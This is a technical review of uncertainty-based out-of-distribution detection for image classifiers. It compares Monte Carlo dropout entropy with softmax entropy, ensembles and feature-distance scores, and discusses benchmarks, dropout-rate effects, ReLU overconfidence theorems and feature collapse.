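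The differences in the accuracy column are a serious problem for this comparison. Energy, nearest neighbour and Mahalanobis all used the ordinary network, which was 87.1% accurate, while the dropout network was 93.0% accurate. That gap is large for networks that differ only by one dropout layer. The ensemble's eight-point lead is also suspiciously large. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues combined five networks on ImageNet, the error fell by only three points, from 22.2% to 19.1%. The ordinary network was probably less accurate than it should have been, perhaps because the early-stopping rule ended its training too soon. With a better network, the three detectors that depend on it might well have scored higher.

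Results also vary widely between studies, even for the same datasets. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the ensemble's AUROC here was about 0.1 lower than that of Mukhoti and colleagues' ensembles. Their ensembles did almost equally well with predictive entropy and mutual information, so the choice of score is unlikely to explain the gap. Differences in training are a more plausible cause. Ranking a dropout result from one paper against an energy or ensemble result from another therefore makes little sense.

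The Mahalanobis score's performance varied especially widely between comparisons. It was among the best detectors in Ray and Srivastava's comparison, with an AUROC of 0.856 on CIFAR-100, but close to chance on the CIFAR-100 subset here, at 0.575. The features came from different networks, and the score depends heavily on how they are distributed. In early experiments for *Don't Collapse Your Features*, a single direction accounted for 54.9% of the features' variance. Some other directions then have very little variance, and because the score divides by these small values, it can magnify differences unrelated to unfamiliarity.

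GOEN, the paper's proposed method, avoids this by rescaling each set of features to length one before computing Mahalanobis distances. It also adds features from an earlier layer, which respond more to texture than to the type of object. A small second network then combines the distance with two other measures, including softmax entropy.

This second network was trained on noise images and 5,000 SVHN images, which gave GOEN an advantage on two of the three OOD sets. The advantage may be modest on SVHN, because a version trained with noise images but no SVHN images still reached 0.922 there. GOEN also reached 0.908 on the CIFAR-100 subset without training on examples from it. This suggests that a well-prepared feature distance can beat MC dropout by a wide margin, although the networks again differed.

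The paper's main result is that leaving out CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the features of each class towards a common centre, raised GOEN's average AUROC from 0.937 to 0.948, while accuracy fell from 93.4% to 93.1%. This would be another case where a better classifier makes a worse detector, but the evidence is weak because each figure comes from one training run, and five runs with CenterLoss gave averages from 0.921 to 0.945.

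The OpenOOD benchmark, which Zhang and colleagues describe, reduces some of these problems by using fixed datasets and testing each detector on several near-OOD and far-OOD sets. Neither of the 2026 preprints uses the full set of OpenOOD tests for CIFAR-10, so their rankings shouldn't be read as OpenOOD results.

### Accuracy and cost

The computation MC dropout needs depends on where the dropout layers are. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses a single dropout layer just before the last layer, so twenty passes take little more computation than one ordinary run. The ensemble needs five full runs for each image and five times the training and storage, but its accuracy was 2.3 percentage points higher than the dropout network's and its average AUROC was 0.010 higher.

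Ray and Srivastava placed dropout after each of the two main blocks of their network and again before the last layer, so only the first block's output can be reused between passes. That block accounts for about 40% of the network's multiplications. Ten passes therefore take as much computation as about 6.4 ordinary runs if the software reuses that output, or ten if it doesn't. Running five separate networks would take less computation in either case, but they would need five times as much training.

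In *Divergent Ensemble Networks*, Chandorkar and Kharbanda (2024) timed small digit classifiers. MC dropout took 0.16 seconds with 97.3% accuracy, and an ensemble took 0.26 seconds with 98.6% accuracy. They don't report how many passes or networks they used, so we can't tell from these times which method is faster in general. In their own design, several branches share the first part of the network, much as dropout passes can reuse the early layers. It took 0.06 seconds with 98.8% accuracy.

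Scores computed from a single forward pass avoid the repeated passes of Monte Carlo dropout, but some need extra memory. The energy score needs only the logits. For CIFAR-10 with 512 features, the Mahalanobis score needs ten class averages and one matrix, about 267,000 numbers. A nearest-neighbour search over 45,000 training images stores about 23 million numbers, or 92 megabytes at 32-bit precision. These scores also work with a classifier already trained without dropout. Sjögren and Trygg point out that requiring dropout can force a trade-off between the classifier's accuracy and the quality of its uncertainty estimates.

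Trying the entropy score takes very little extra computation if the classifier already has a dropout layer near the end. If dropout occurs throughout the network, the comparisons above don't show that ten or more passes are more useful than a feature distance from a single pass.

### Why different average entropies are not enough

Some papers support their methods by showing that average entropy is high on unfamiliar images. Chandorkar and Kharbanda, for example, trained on MNIST and reported that entropy on notMNIST letters averaged 0.60 for MC dropout and 0.67 for an ensemble. They gave no average for digits and no AUROC, so these figures don't show whether either method could separate letters from digits.

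An average for the digits would help, but the two averages wouldn't be enough to judge how well the score separates digits from letters. Suppose every digit has an entropy between 0.05 and 0.15, with an average of 0.10, while half of the letters have an entropy of 1.20 and the other half 0.01. The letters' average is about 0.61, six times the digits' average. But the AUROC is 0.5, the same as for a random score, because half of the letters score above every digit and the other half score below every digit. If instead every digit scored 0.10 and every letter 0.11, the averages would be almost equal, but a threshold between them would separate the groups perfectly.

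The peak near zero that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found is a less extreme version of the first case. Suppose that 80% of the letters score higher than every digit, while the other 20% have the same distribution of scores as the digits. A letter from the smaller group scores higher than a random digit half the time, so the AUROC is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.90. But to catch 95% of all letters, the detector must catch three-quarters of the smaller group, and the threshold that does so also flags three-quarters of the digits, so FPR95 is 75%. Adding more letters with high entropy would raise the letters' average entropy and the AUROC, but the letters that score like digits would be no easier to detect.

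### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

A short formula gives the effect of rarity, which AUROC and FPR95 ignore. Let r be the share of inputs that are OOD, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of ID inputs it flags by mistake. The share of alarms that are correct is then

r × c / (r × c + (1 − r) × f)

Suppose 1% of inputs are OOD and the detector catches 95% of them while flagging 30% of the ID inputs. Among 10,000 inputs, it raises 95 correct alarms and 2,970 false ones, so only about 3% of its alarms are correct. For half of them to be correct, it would have to flag fewer than 1% of the ID inputs while still catching 95% of the OOD inputs.

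A false-alarm rate of 30% is fairly optimistic for the score. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves of equal width after some rescaling, catching 95% of OOD inputs with 30% false alarms would require an AUROC of about 0.94, higher than any of the dropout AUROCs above. Under the same assumption, catching 95% at the AUROC of 0.842 that Ray and Srivastava report for CIFAR-100 would mean a false-alarm rate of about 59%, and fewer than 2% of alarms would be correct.

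They report an FPR95 of 24.5% for MC dropout, which is hard to reconcile with that AUROC. An ROC curve through this point would have an area of at least 0.852, unless part of the curve fell below a straight line between two of its points. Every detector in their comparison has the same mismatch, so the AUROCs and FPR95 values may not come from the same calculation. Even at a false-alarm rate of 24.5%, fewer than 4% of alarms would be correct if 1% of inputs were OOD.

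A stricter threshold flags fewer ID inputs but misses more OOD inputs. Under the same bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.842 and a threshold that flags 5% of ID inputs would catch about 41% of OOD inputs. If 100 of 10,000 inputs were OOD, someone would have to check 536 flagged inputs to find 41 of them, and the classifier would treat the other 59 as ID.

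## How much of the separation comes from dropout, and how much from entropy?

Many comparisons between MC dropout and the maximum softmax probability change two things at once. They summarise the class probabilities by their entropy instead of the top probability, and they take those probabilities from an average of dropout passes instead of one ordinary run. Crossing the two choices gives four possible scores:

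| Source of the probabilities | Top probability | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| One run with dropout off | Maximum softmax probability | Softmax entropy |
| Average of many dropout passes | Top averaged probability | Predictive entropy |

If predictive entropy has a higher AUROC than the maximum softmax probability, the gain could come from entropy, from dropout or from both. Comparing both scores with softmax entropy, which is computed from a single pass without dropout, separates the two effects. Softmax entropy differs from the maximum softmax probability only in how it summarizes the probabilities, and from predictive entropy only in where the probabilities come from. If it detects unfamiliar inputs as well as predictive entropy does, the extra dropout passes are unnecessary.

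Sjögren and Trygg's comparison does not answer this question, because dropout entropy's 0.060 advantage over the maximum softmax probability might have come entirely from entropy.

Turning dropout on changes the entropy in two ways:

predictive entropy = softmax entropy + (expected entropy − softmax entropy) + mutual information

The bracketed term is the average change in a single output's entropy when a mask removes part of the network, and it can be negative. Mutual information comes from disagreement among the passes. Dropout improves AUROC only if these two terms move unfamiliar inputs above familiar ones in the ranking. Raising every input's score by 0.2 would leave AUROC unchanged.

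### A test with eleven levels of difficulty

Galil and colleagues measured the effects of entropy and dropout separately on ImageNet classifiers. They took unfamiliar images from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection that contains the 1,000 training classes and thousands of others. They removed the training classes and any class that was a broader or narrower version of one, such as "bear", because "brown bear" is a training class. They also removed pool tables, because photographs of them usually show pool balls, another training class. In an earlier version of the study, *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?* (2022), they were left with 12,563 unfamiliar classes of 200 images each.

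They then built a separate benchmark for each combination of classifier and score:

1. Average the classifier's confidence over 150 images from each unfamiliar class. (For entropy, confidence is the entropy with a minus sign.)
2. Sort the classes from lowest to highest average confidence. A class with high confidence is hard to detect.
3. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, one class at a time.
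4. Take the windows at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile, which gives severity levels 0 to 10.
5. At each level, measure AUROC with the remaining 50 images per class against familiar ImageNet images.

Building a new benchmark for each score prevents an unfair comparison. If researchers choose images because one score fails on them, other scores will look better on those images. ImageNet-O has this bias because its images were chosen for being hard to detect as out-of-distribution using the top probability from ResNet-50, a 50-layer network. Every other classifier that Galil and colleagues tested did better on ImageNet-O than ResNet-50 did.

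However, level 5 for softmax entropy and level 5 for predictive entropy may contain different classes, so a higher AUROC doesn't prove that one score separates the same images better. The levels also depend on the scale of the score. Suppose class A has two images with top probabilities of 0.50 and 0.99, while both images in class B have 0.80. Class B has the higher average, 0.80 versus 0.745. Converting each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), keeps all the images in the same order but gives class A the higher average, 2.3 versus 1.4. Two scores that rank every image identically could therefore have different classes at each level and slightly different AUROCs, which makes small gains hard to interpret.

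This problem is less serious at level 10. Galil and colleagues argue that if classifier A does better on its own hardest classes than classifier B does on B's hardest classes, then A must also do better than B on B's hardest classes, because no set of classes is harder for A than its own hardest set. The same reasoning applies to two scores, but it assumes that the classes with the highest average confidence also have the lowest AUROC, which is likely but not certain.

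### What entropy and dropout each added

Replacing the top probability with softmax entropy improved detection in most cases. The median classifier gained at every level except 7, 8 and 9. One likely reason is that entropy also uses the other 999 probabilities. Suppose two images both have a top probability of 0.6. The entropy is 0.67 if the remaining 0.4 is on a single class, and 2.15 if it is spread evenly over 40 classes. For a familiar image of a dog, the probability may well be split between two breeds, while a spread over 40 classes suggests that no class fits the image.

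Galil and colleagues averaged 30 MC dropout passes and computed predictive entropy from the result. This score beat the maximum softmax probability, with the largest gains at low severity levels. Comparing it with softmax entropy isolates the effect of dropout. Dropout gave a slight advantage at most severity levels and a larger one at low severity, though a few classifiers did much better or much worse with it.

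The 2022 version concluded that entropy alone didn't explain the improvement from MC dropout. The two findings are compatible, since dropout can contribute to the gain without accounting for all of it. Galil and colleagues show the gains as box plots without a numerical average, so they don't establish exactly what share came from dropout.

The effect also depended on the type of network. In 2022 Galil and colleagues tested MC dropout on the small, efficient MobileNetV2 and MobileNetV3 and on VGG, an older and larger network. The 2023 results also include vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Dropout helped some networks, such as the MobileNets, more at low severity and others, such as the vision transformers, more at high severity. A particular classifier may not get the typical gain, but an engineer can check whether the dropout passes help by computing softmax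 entropy and predictive entropy for the same network and images.

Changing the score can affect detection much more than dropout does. Using the highest logit instead of the top probability made detection worse for most classifiers, but improved it by 10.6% for one large vision transformer. That transformer, scored by its highest logit, gave the best detection in the study.

With the top probability as the score, detection at severity level 10 was close to chance for all 525 classifiers. The gain from MC dropout shrank as severity increased, so dropout helps least with the classes that are hardest to detect. The Viceroy butterfly was at level 10 for most or all of the classifiers. It differs from the Monarch, a training class, by a black line across each hindwing. The classifiers were never trained to tell the two species apart, so nothing in their training required them to use that line.

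Most unfamiliar classes were not hard for every classifier. With a few exceptions, such as the Viceroy, each class appeared at every level for at least one classifier. However, many classifiers mislabelled some individual images in the same way. For example, 105 classifiers labelled one Viceroy photograph as a fox squirrel. If networks with different weights can give the same strange answer, dropout passes that share one set of weights might easily do so too, although Galil and colleagues didn't check this.

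Other tests also suggest that the benefit of averaging varies. In Raina and Schmah's variational networks, averaging gave a clear gain over an ordinary network's softmax entropy on MNIST but almost none on CIFAR-10. *What classifiers know what they don't?* (Belghazi and Lopez-Paz, 2021) describes a test-bed with eight training algorithms and six uncertainty measures, which lets researchers change the algorithm while keeping the measure fixed. Combining separately trained ordinary classifiers and using a single MIMO (multi-input multi-output) network, which learns to make several predictions in one run, were the two approaches that performed best on both familiar and unfamiliar classes.

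### Mistakes on familiar images

MC dropout had the opposite effect on a related task, recognising when a classifier has mislabelled a familiar image. Here AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct prediction. *What Can We Learn From The Selective Prediction And Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023), a companion paper, found that predictive entropy from 30 dropout passes consistently did worse than the top probability from an ordinary pass without dropout. The 2022 version gives figures for 11 networks. AUROC fell in all of them, by 0.007 to 0.023, while classification accuracy fell by at most 0.22 percentage points.

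This comparison again changes both the summary and the source of the probabilities, so the worse ranking could come from entropy alone rather than dropout. If a classifier's probabilities are accurate, the top probability is the chance that its prediction is right, which is what this task needs. An image with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 has an entropy of 0.69 and a 50% chance of a correct label. The image above with 0.6 on one class and the rest spread over 40 others has a 60% chance, but its entropy is 2.15, so ranking by entropy would wrongly treat it as more likely to be mislabeled.

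A system that uses one score to find both unfamiliar images and ordinary mistakes may therefore catch more of the images but miss more of the mistakes. An engineer can avoid this trade-off by using the top probability from an ordinary run to find mistakes and predictive entropy only to find unfamiliar images.

### Dropout rate

The ImageNet test used networks that other people had already trained, so it doesn't show how the gain depends on the dropout rate. If the only dropout layer is just before the last layer, the rate has a simple effect. Each logit is a sum of features f₁ to fₙ multiplied by weights w₁ to wₙ, plus a constant. At a dropout rate of p, the software sets each feature to zero with probability p and divides the rest by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the logit across passes is then

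p/(1 − p) × (w₁²f₁² + … + wₙ²fₙ²)

The factor p/(1 − p) is 0.11 at a dropout rate of 0.1 and 1 at a rate of 0.5, so with the same weights, the higher rate triples the logits' standard deviation. This happens for familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike, and it can raise the scores of both. Any difference in disagreement between the two groups has to come from their features and the trained weights.

*Know Where To Drop Your Weights* (Kamath, Gnaneshwar and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) tested several drop rates using DropConnect, a close relative of dropout. Dropout removes a unit's input to the whole next layer, whereas DropConnect removes individual weights, so a unit can lose its connection to one unit in the next layer and keep its other connections.

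They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, used SVHN house numbers as the OOD set, and computed predictive entropy from 25 passes. They also varied how many early layers they "froze", meaning those layers dropped no weights. The table shows part of their results.

| Frozen early layers | Drop rate | AUROC | Mean entropy, CIFAR-10 (ID) | Mean entropy, SVHN (OOD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.883 | 0.177 | 0.747 |
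| 0 | 0.2 | 0.887 | 0.196 | 0.731 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.866 | 0.219 | 0.732 |
| 16 | 0.1 | 0.896 | 0.134 | 0.764 |
| 16 | 0.2 | 0.887 | 0.140 | 0.722 |
| 16 | 0.3 | 0.888 | 0.138 | 0.695 |

With no frozen layers, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 increased the average entropy of familiar images by 0.042 and lowered that of the house numbers by 0.015. This narrowed the gap between the two groups, and AUROC fell from 0.883 to 0.866. Kamath and colleagues report one AUROC per setting, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

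AUROC stayed between 0.866 and 0.896 across all 15 settings they tried. They had expected larger differences and suggested that DropConnect might not measure epistemic uncertainty well. Another possible explanation is that most of the separation came from the entropy of a single run, as the ImageNet results would suggest. This experiment can't confirm that because it didn't include a network without DropConnect.

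Tuning the dropout rate to make entropy high on mistakes and low on correct answers may not help OOD detection, because a score can get better at detecting unfamiliar inputs while getting worse at detecting mistakes, as the ImageNet networks show. The choice of dropout rate and other settings can still matter a good deal for detecting mistakes. On the noisiest toy problem of Asgharnezhad and colleagues, the new loss alone raised the share of predictions that were either correct and certain or wrong and uncertain by 3.5 percentage points. Adding a search over these settings raised it by a further 8.5 points with one search algorithm but lowered it by 0.5 points with another.

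### Which layers have dropout

At all three dropout rates in the table, freezing the first 16 layers gave an AUROC at least as high as dropping weights in every layer. This supports restricting the randomness to late layers, which also saves computation. Kamath and colleagues say that the number of frozen layers changed AUROC by less than 1%, but at a dropout rate of 0.3, AUROC ranged from 0.866 to 0.888.

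This seems to conflict with Ovadia and colleagues' finding that dropout in the last layer alone gave less uncertainty on altered images than dropout throughout the network, but less uncertainty doesn't have to mean worse detection. When Kamath and colleagues froze 16 layers at a dropout rate of 0.3, average entropy fell by 0.081 on familiar images and by only 0.037 on house numbers, and AUROC rose.

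In another experiment, Kamath and colleagues trained networks with DropConnect in every layer, at several drop rates, and froze different numbers of layers only at test time. At low drop rates at test time, the entropy was almost the same however many layers they froze. At higher rates, freezing more layers reduced it. The effect of placement therefore depends on the rate, so tuning either one alone may miss the best combination.

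Recent studies apply dropout in very different ways. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* adds it after every batch-normalisation layer. *Don't Collapse Your Features* uses one dropout layer at a rate of 0.5. *Effect of Photoplethysmogram Artifacts on Uncertainty in Atrial Fibrillation Detection* (2026), which analyses pulse signals measured with light, uses the same rate but in both the convolutional and the fully connected layers of one of its networks. All three call their method Monte Carlo dropout, but the amount of randomness in the passes may differ greatly.

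Each layer can also have its own dropout rate. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), which uses neural networks to approximate engineering simulations, notes that layers can contribute differently to uncertainty. However, searching for separate rates takes far more computation as the number of dropout layers grows. Five candidate rates and six dropout layers give 5⁶, or 15,625, combinations. The paper's method instead learns the rates during training with Concrete Dropout, although the paper cautions that the resulting spread may still need adjusting on held-out data.

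*Rate-In* (Zeevi, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2024) chooses a dropout rate for each layer and each input at test time, without using labels. Its algorithm applies dropout to a layer, estimates how much information about the layer's original values is lost, and compares that information loss with a fixed limit. It lowers the dropout rate if the loss is too large and raises the rate otherwise, repeating the process until the loss is close to the limit. It then moves on to the next layer.

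Zeevi and colleagues tested Rate-In on synthetic data and medical images. In one example, a network outlined the prostate in MRI scans at dropout rates from 1% to 16%. Fixed rates spread uncertainty across much of the image, while Rate-In kept it concentrated along tissue boundaries, where the outline was hard to determine. They also report better-calibrated uncertainty than with fixed rates, but these results concern difficult parts of medical images, not inputs from unfamiliar sources.

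Adapting the dropout rate could weaken predictive entropy as an OOD score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Molecular Complexes via Diffusion Models for Irregular Graphs* (2025) describes the intuition that dropout disrupts unfamiliar inputs more easily than familiar ones, which can tolerate high rates. If so, Rate-In would assign lower rates to unfamiliar inputs, which would tend to make their passes agree more and lower their predictive entropy. The paper avoids this problem by combining three signals from Rate-In into a separate OOD score that uses the difference in robustness as evidence.

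### Training with dropout or adding it later

An engineer can also add dropout to a network that was trained without it. This avoids retraining, but the score may be less useful, because training with dropout encourages the forward passes to agree on familiar inputs. Without that training, random masks may disrupt predictions on familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

*Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) compares dropout added after training with dropout used during training on regression problems, including crowd counting. It finds that the added dropout can compete if the engineer rescales the uncertainty suitably. The need for rescaling would not by itself hurt an OOD detector, because rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores. But the results are about how well the uncertainty matches errors in predicted numbers, so they don't establish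 that a classifier's entropy would separate unfamiliar inputs equally well.

The engineer also has to choose a dropout rate for a network trained without dropout. *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2019) proposes choosing the rates after training by minimising the negative log-likelihood, which is low when the network gives high probability to the true labels. This requires labelled data but no retraining. But if those data contain only familiar inputs, the procedure doesn't directly test which rates would make unfamiliar inputs stand out.

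Changing how a network learns its weights can also improve detection, even when the network still uses dropout at test time. *Maxitive Donsker-Varadhan Formulation for Possibilistic Variational Inference* (2025) combined MC dropout with CBOpt, a different method for updating the weights, in a 20-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. AUROC against SVHN was higher than with standard MC dropout.

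## Why can the score stay low on an unfamiliar input?

Predictive entropy is near zero whenever every pass puts nearly all its probability on the same class, even if that class is wrong. Some of the notMNIST letters that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues gave to their digit classifier scored this low. Under the Bayesian argument for the score, the passes should disagree on such inputs, and each pass does run with a different part of the network missing.

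### How the passes can agree on a wrong class

A hypothetical classifier has two classes, A and B, and one dropout layer of 100 units just before the output. The logit margin is the logit for A minus the logit for B. An input that belongs to neither class activates all 100 units, and each unit adds 0.1 to the margin. With dropout off, the margin is 10 and softmax gives class A a probability of 0.99995.

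At a dropout rate of 0.5, the software drops each unit with probability one half and doubles the contribution of the others to 0.2, so the margin is still 10 on average. Each unit's contribution has a variance of 0.01, so the sum over 100 units has a variance of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Even a pass with a margin of 7, three standard deviations below the average, gives A a probability of 0.999. No pass can make B more probable than A, because every unit's contribution is towards A. Averaged over all masks, the probability of B is about 0.00007 and the predictive entropy is about 0.0008 nats, out of a maximum of 0.69.

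Raising the dropout rate changes the entropy very little. At a rate of 0.9, each pass keeps only about ten units and the standard deviation rises to 3, but the entropy is still only about 0.01.

The score is very different if the units oppose one another. Suppose 55 units each add 1 to the margin and the other 45 each subtract 1. The margin with dropout off is still 10, so an ordinary run gives the same probabilities as before. But the margin's standard deviation across passes is now 10, about one pass in seven favours B, and the predictive entropy is 0.44. Dropout can reveal a confident mistake if the confidence depends on a balance between opposing units, but not if all the units support the same answer.

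Dropout training tends to spread the evidence for a class over many units, because variation between passes increases the loss on training inputs. If an unfamiliar input happens to activate those same units, its passes will also give similar predictions. The variation shrinks as the number of units grows. When n units contribute equally to a margin m, the standard deviation of the margin across passes is m/√n at a dropout rate of 0.5. For a margin of 10, that is 1 with 100 units and 0.44 with 512.

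### Inputs far from the training data

Doubling the input to a ReLU unit doubles its output, so if the network has no biases (constants that each layer adds), doubling every value in the input doubles every logit. This holds on every pass, because a mask only multiplies each unit by a fixed number. The average margin and its standard deviation both double, so their ratio stays the same. Each pass still becomes more certain, because softmax depends on the size of the margin.

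| Contributions to the margin | Average margin | Standard deviation | Predictive entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units add 0.1 each | 10 | 1 | 0.0008 |
| The same input, doubled | 20 | 2 | 0.0000003 |
| 55 units add 1 each, 45 subtract 1 each | 10 | 10 | 0.44 |
| The same input, doubled | 20 | 20 | 0.44 |

Doubling the input doesn't change which class each pass favours. The score falls towards zero if the passes agreed, and stays close to the entropy of the split if they didn't. Moving the input further from the training data doesn't raise the score in either case.

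#### A theorem about single networks

Most real networks have biases. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a single ReLU network still becomes arbitrarily confident as an input grows. Their proof starts from the fact that such a network divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Within each region, the logits are

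f(x) = Vx + a

where V is a matrix with one row per class and a is a vector. As someone multiplies an input by larger and larger numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate set by its row of V. The logit with the highest rate pulls away from the others, and the probability of its class approaches 1.

The theorem requires a network whose only non-linear parts are ReLU units, leaky ReLU units, or max pooling, which takes the largest of several values. V must not have two identical rows in any region, because the logits of those two classes would then change at the same rate. The result holds for almost every direction in which an input can grow, provided it can grow without limit. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images, because pixel values have a fixed range.

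They measured how far uniform random noise had to be scaled before ordinary networks gave some class a probability of 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN. When they forced the scaled pixels back into the valid range, each network still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the images. So the problem can occur with valid images, though very strange ones. On smoothed noise that they hadn't scaled in this way, the average top probability was only 0.46 for the MNIST network and 0.83 for the CIFAR-10 network.

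The theorem applies to each dropout pass separately, because a mask only removes units and leaves a ReLU network. The top probability in a pass approaches 1 if that pass's matrices meet the theorem's condition. But predictive entropy falls to zero only if the passes also have the same top class, which the theorem doesn't guarantee.

#### A theorem about averaged predictions

Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that predictive entropy from dropout passes approaches a fixed value as one value in the input grows without limit and the others stay fixed, as when a single measurement in a patient's record becomes extreme. The result requires every pass to be a ReLU network. It also requires that, in the linear region where the input ends up, each input value affects each logit in every pass. Mutual information, the variance across passes and the maximum softmax probability also approach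 fixed values under these conditions.

That fixed value isn't necessarily low. For a single network, Ulmer and Cinà show that one class's probability approaches 1 if the growing value affects each logit at a different rate. They don't prove this for an average of several passes, and they leave open how disagreement between the networks affects the final score. A score that settles at 0.44, as in the table above, would exceed many thresholds. The theorem rules out a score that keeps rising with distance, which is weaker than their conclusion that these methods cannot reliably detect OOD inputs.

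In an illustration of the theorem with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class, a single network, MC dropout and an ordinary ensemble all had large open regions of constant uncertainty. The dropout plot showed mutual information, not predictive entropy. An ensemble trained to keep its members different had fewer such regions. The theorem's condition fails where a boundary between classes runs parallel to the growing value, but for one classifier only about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero entry in V.

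Neither theorem covers every modern network. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether their result extends to GELU units, a common smooth alternative to ReLU. Their argument also doesn't work for categorical inputs, because it depends on input values growing larger, which categories cannot do.

#### Changing what happens far away

Some networks do become uncertain far from their training data. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink with distance from the training examples. Hein and colleagues prove that every logit approaches zero far from all the examples, so the class probabilities become equal.

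Researchers trained ReLU networks on noise images as well as ordinary ones. The target was equal probabilities for all classes, both on the noise images and on the most confidently classified images near them. For a CIFAR-10 network, the median factor by which inputs had to be scaled to reach 99.9% confidence rose from 8.1 to 45.3, so high confidence still occurred, but farther from the data. The AUROC of the top probability rose from 0.850 to 0.981 against SVHN house numbers but hardly changed against CIFAR-100 photographs, going from 0.856 to 0.852. High confidence far from the training data is therefore unlikely to be the main reason that detectors miss images resembling the training classes.

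*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) instead adds an extra class to the network's output and proves that this prevents arbitrarily high confidence in the original classes. In a ReLU network, the extra class dominates the others far from the training data. An output with almost all its probability on the extra class still has low entropy, so an engineer would have to treat a high probability for that class as the warning.

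### Feature collapse

An unfamiliar image can also get a low score because the network's hidden layers map it to features similar to those of a familiar image. A classifier needs only enough information to tell its training classes apart, and it can discard the rest. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) describes the resulting feature collapse, in which the features of OOD inputs overlap with those of ID inputs, and credits the term to van Amersfoort and colleagues (2020). The tutorial *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* lists overconfident predictions on OOD inputs as a consequence.

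In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, for example, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an 18-layer network on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10, and it reached 95% accuracy. They then gave it pictures of dogs. Training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, and the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats'. The Mahalanobis score, which measures distance in those features, had an AUROC of only 0.537.

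If the only dropout layer comes after those features, as in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, the extra passes cannot recover the lost information, because the output of each pass depends only on the features and the random mask. If a dog and a cat have identical features, their outputs vary across passes in the same way, so no score computed from those passes, including predictive entropy and mutual information, can separate them.

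Dropout in earlier layers might detect unfamiliar inputs better. Two images can produce the same features through different units in those layers, so dropping some of the units could change one image's features more than the other's. But this isn't guaranteed, and Kamath and colleagues found no loss of AUROC when they stopped dropping weights in the first 16 layers, with house-number images as the out-of-distribution data.

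Entropy can also miss an unfamiliar input whose features differ from those of familiar inputs. Suppose the margin between cat and truck is 5 times one feature plus 0 times another. A familiar cat has feature values of 2 and 0, and an unfamiliar dog has values of 2 and 6. Both have a margin of 10, and dropping the second feature doesn't change either margin, so their entropies are the same on average. A detector that measures distance between features could still detect the difference in the second feature, which is one way it can outperform dropout entropy on the same network.

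#### Preserving distances between inputs

One remedy for feature collapse is to limit how much the network can shrink or stretch the distance between two inputs. If h(x) stands for the features of input x, the requirement is

L₁ × ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖h(x) − h(x′)‖ ≤ L₂ × ‖x − x′‖

for fixed positive numbers L₁ and L₂. The lower limit stops different inputs from landing on the same features, and the upper limit stops tiny changes from having huge effects.

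*On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) enforces these limits with residual connections and spectral normalisation. A residual connection adds a layer's input to its output, giving x + g(x). Spectral normalisation restricts how much g can stretch distances. If g multiplies any distance by at most 0.8, it can cancel at most 80% of the difference between two inputs, so at least 20% remains. The method must also restrict batch normalisation, which can stretch distances too. Its uncertainty was close to ideal on a dataset of two crescents of points, but it came from a Gaussian process on the features, not from dropout.

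Preventing collapse doesn't by itself fix the entropy score. When Mukhoti and colleagues compared digits with clothing, the densities of the two groups' features overlapped in a network without these restrictions but not in the network with them. The AUROC of softmax entropy, however, hardly differed between their networks. Ambiguous digits lowered the AUROC in all of them. But the result also fits the dog and cat example, because separate features help entropy only if the last layer turns the difference into uncertainty about the class.

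### Gaps in a digit classifier's uncertainty

Smith and Gal also found confident mistakes on their map of a dropout network's uncertainty, where each point represents a decoded image. The uncertainty was reasonable near the training digits, but elsewhere the map had "holes" where the network was very confident about images that were essentially nonsense. It classified one of these images as a 2.

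One suspected explanation is that dropout captures only part of the posterior. Several quite different groups of weight settings, called modes, can fit the data well, and variational inference tends to settle on one of them. One reason is that the approximating distribution may be too simple to cover several modes. Another is that the KL divergence heavily penalises an approximation for putting probability where the posterior has almost none.

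Suppose the posterior puts nearly half its probability on each of two modes and only one part in a million on the gap between them. An approximation that covers only one mode has a KL divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. One that spreads its probability equally over both modes and the gap has a divergence of about 4.0, because of the penalty for putting probability in the gap. Training therefore selects the first approximation, which misses half of the plausible models, and the score no longer reflects any disagreement between the two modes.

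To address this, Smith and Gal trained several dropout networks from different random starting weights, hoping they would settle in different modes, and pooled all their passes. If every pass of two networks labels a nonsense image as a 2 and every pass of a third labels it as a 3, each network alone has an entropy near zero, but the pooled average has an entropy of 0.64. Even a small ensemble removed some of the regions of false confidence from their map, which plotted mutual information in this test. Djupskås and colleagues got a similar benefit from combining dropout networks on regression problems.

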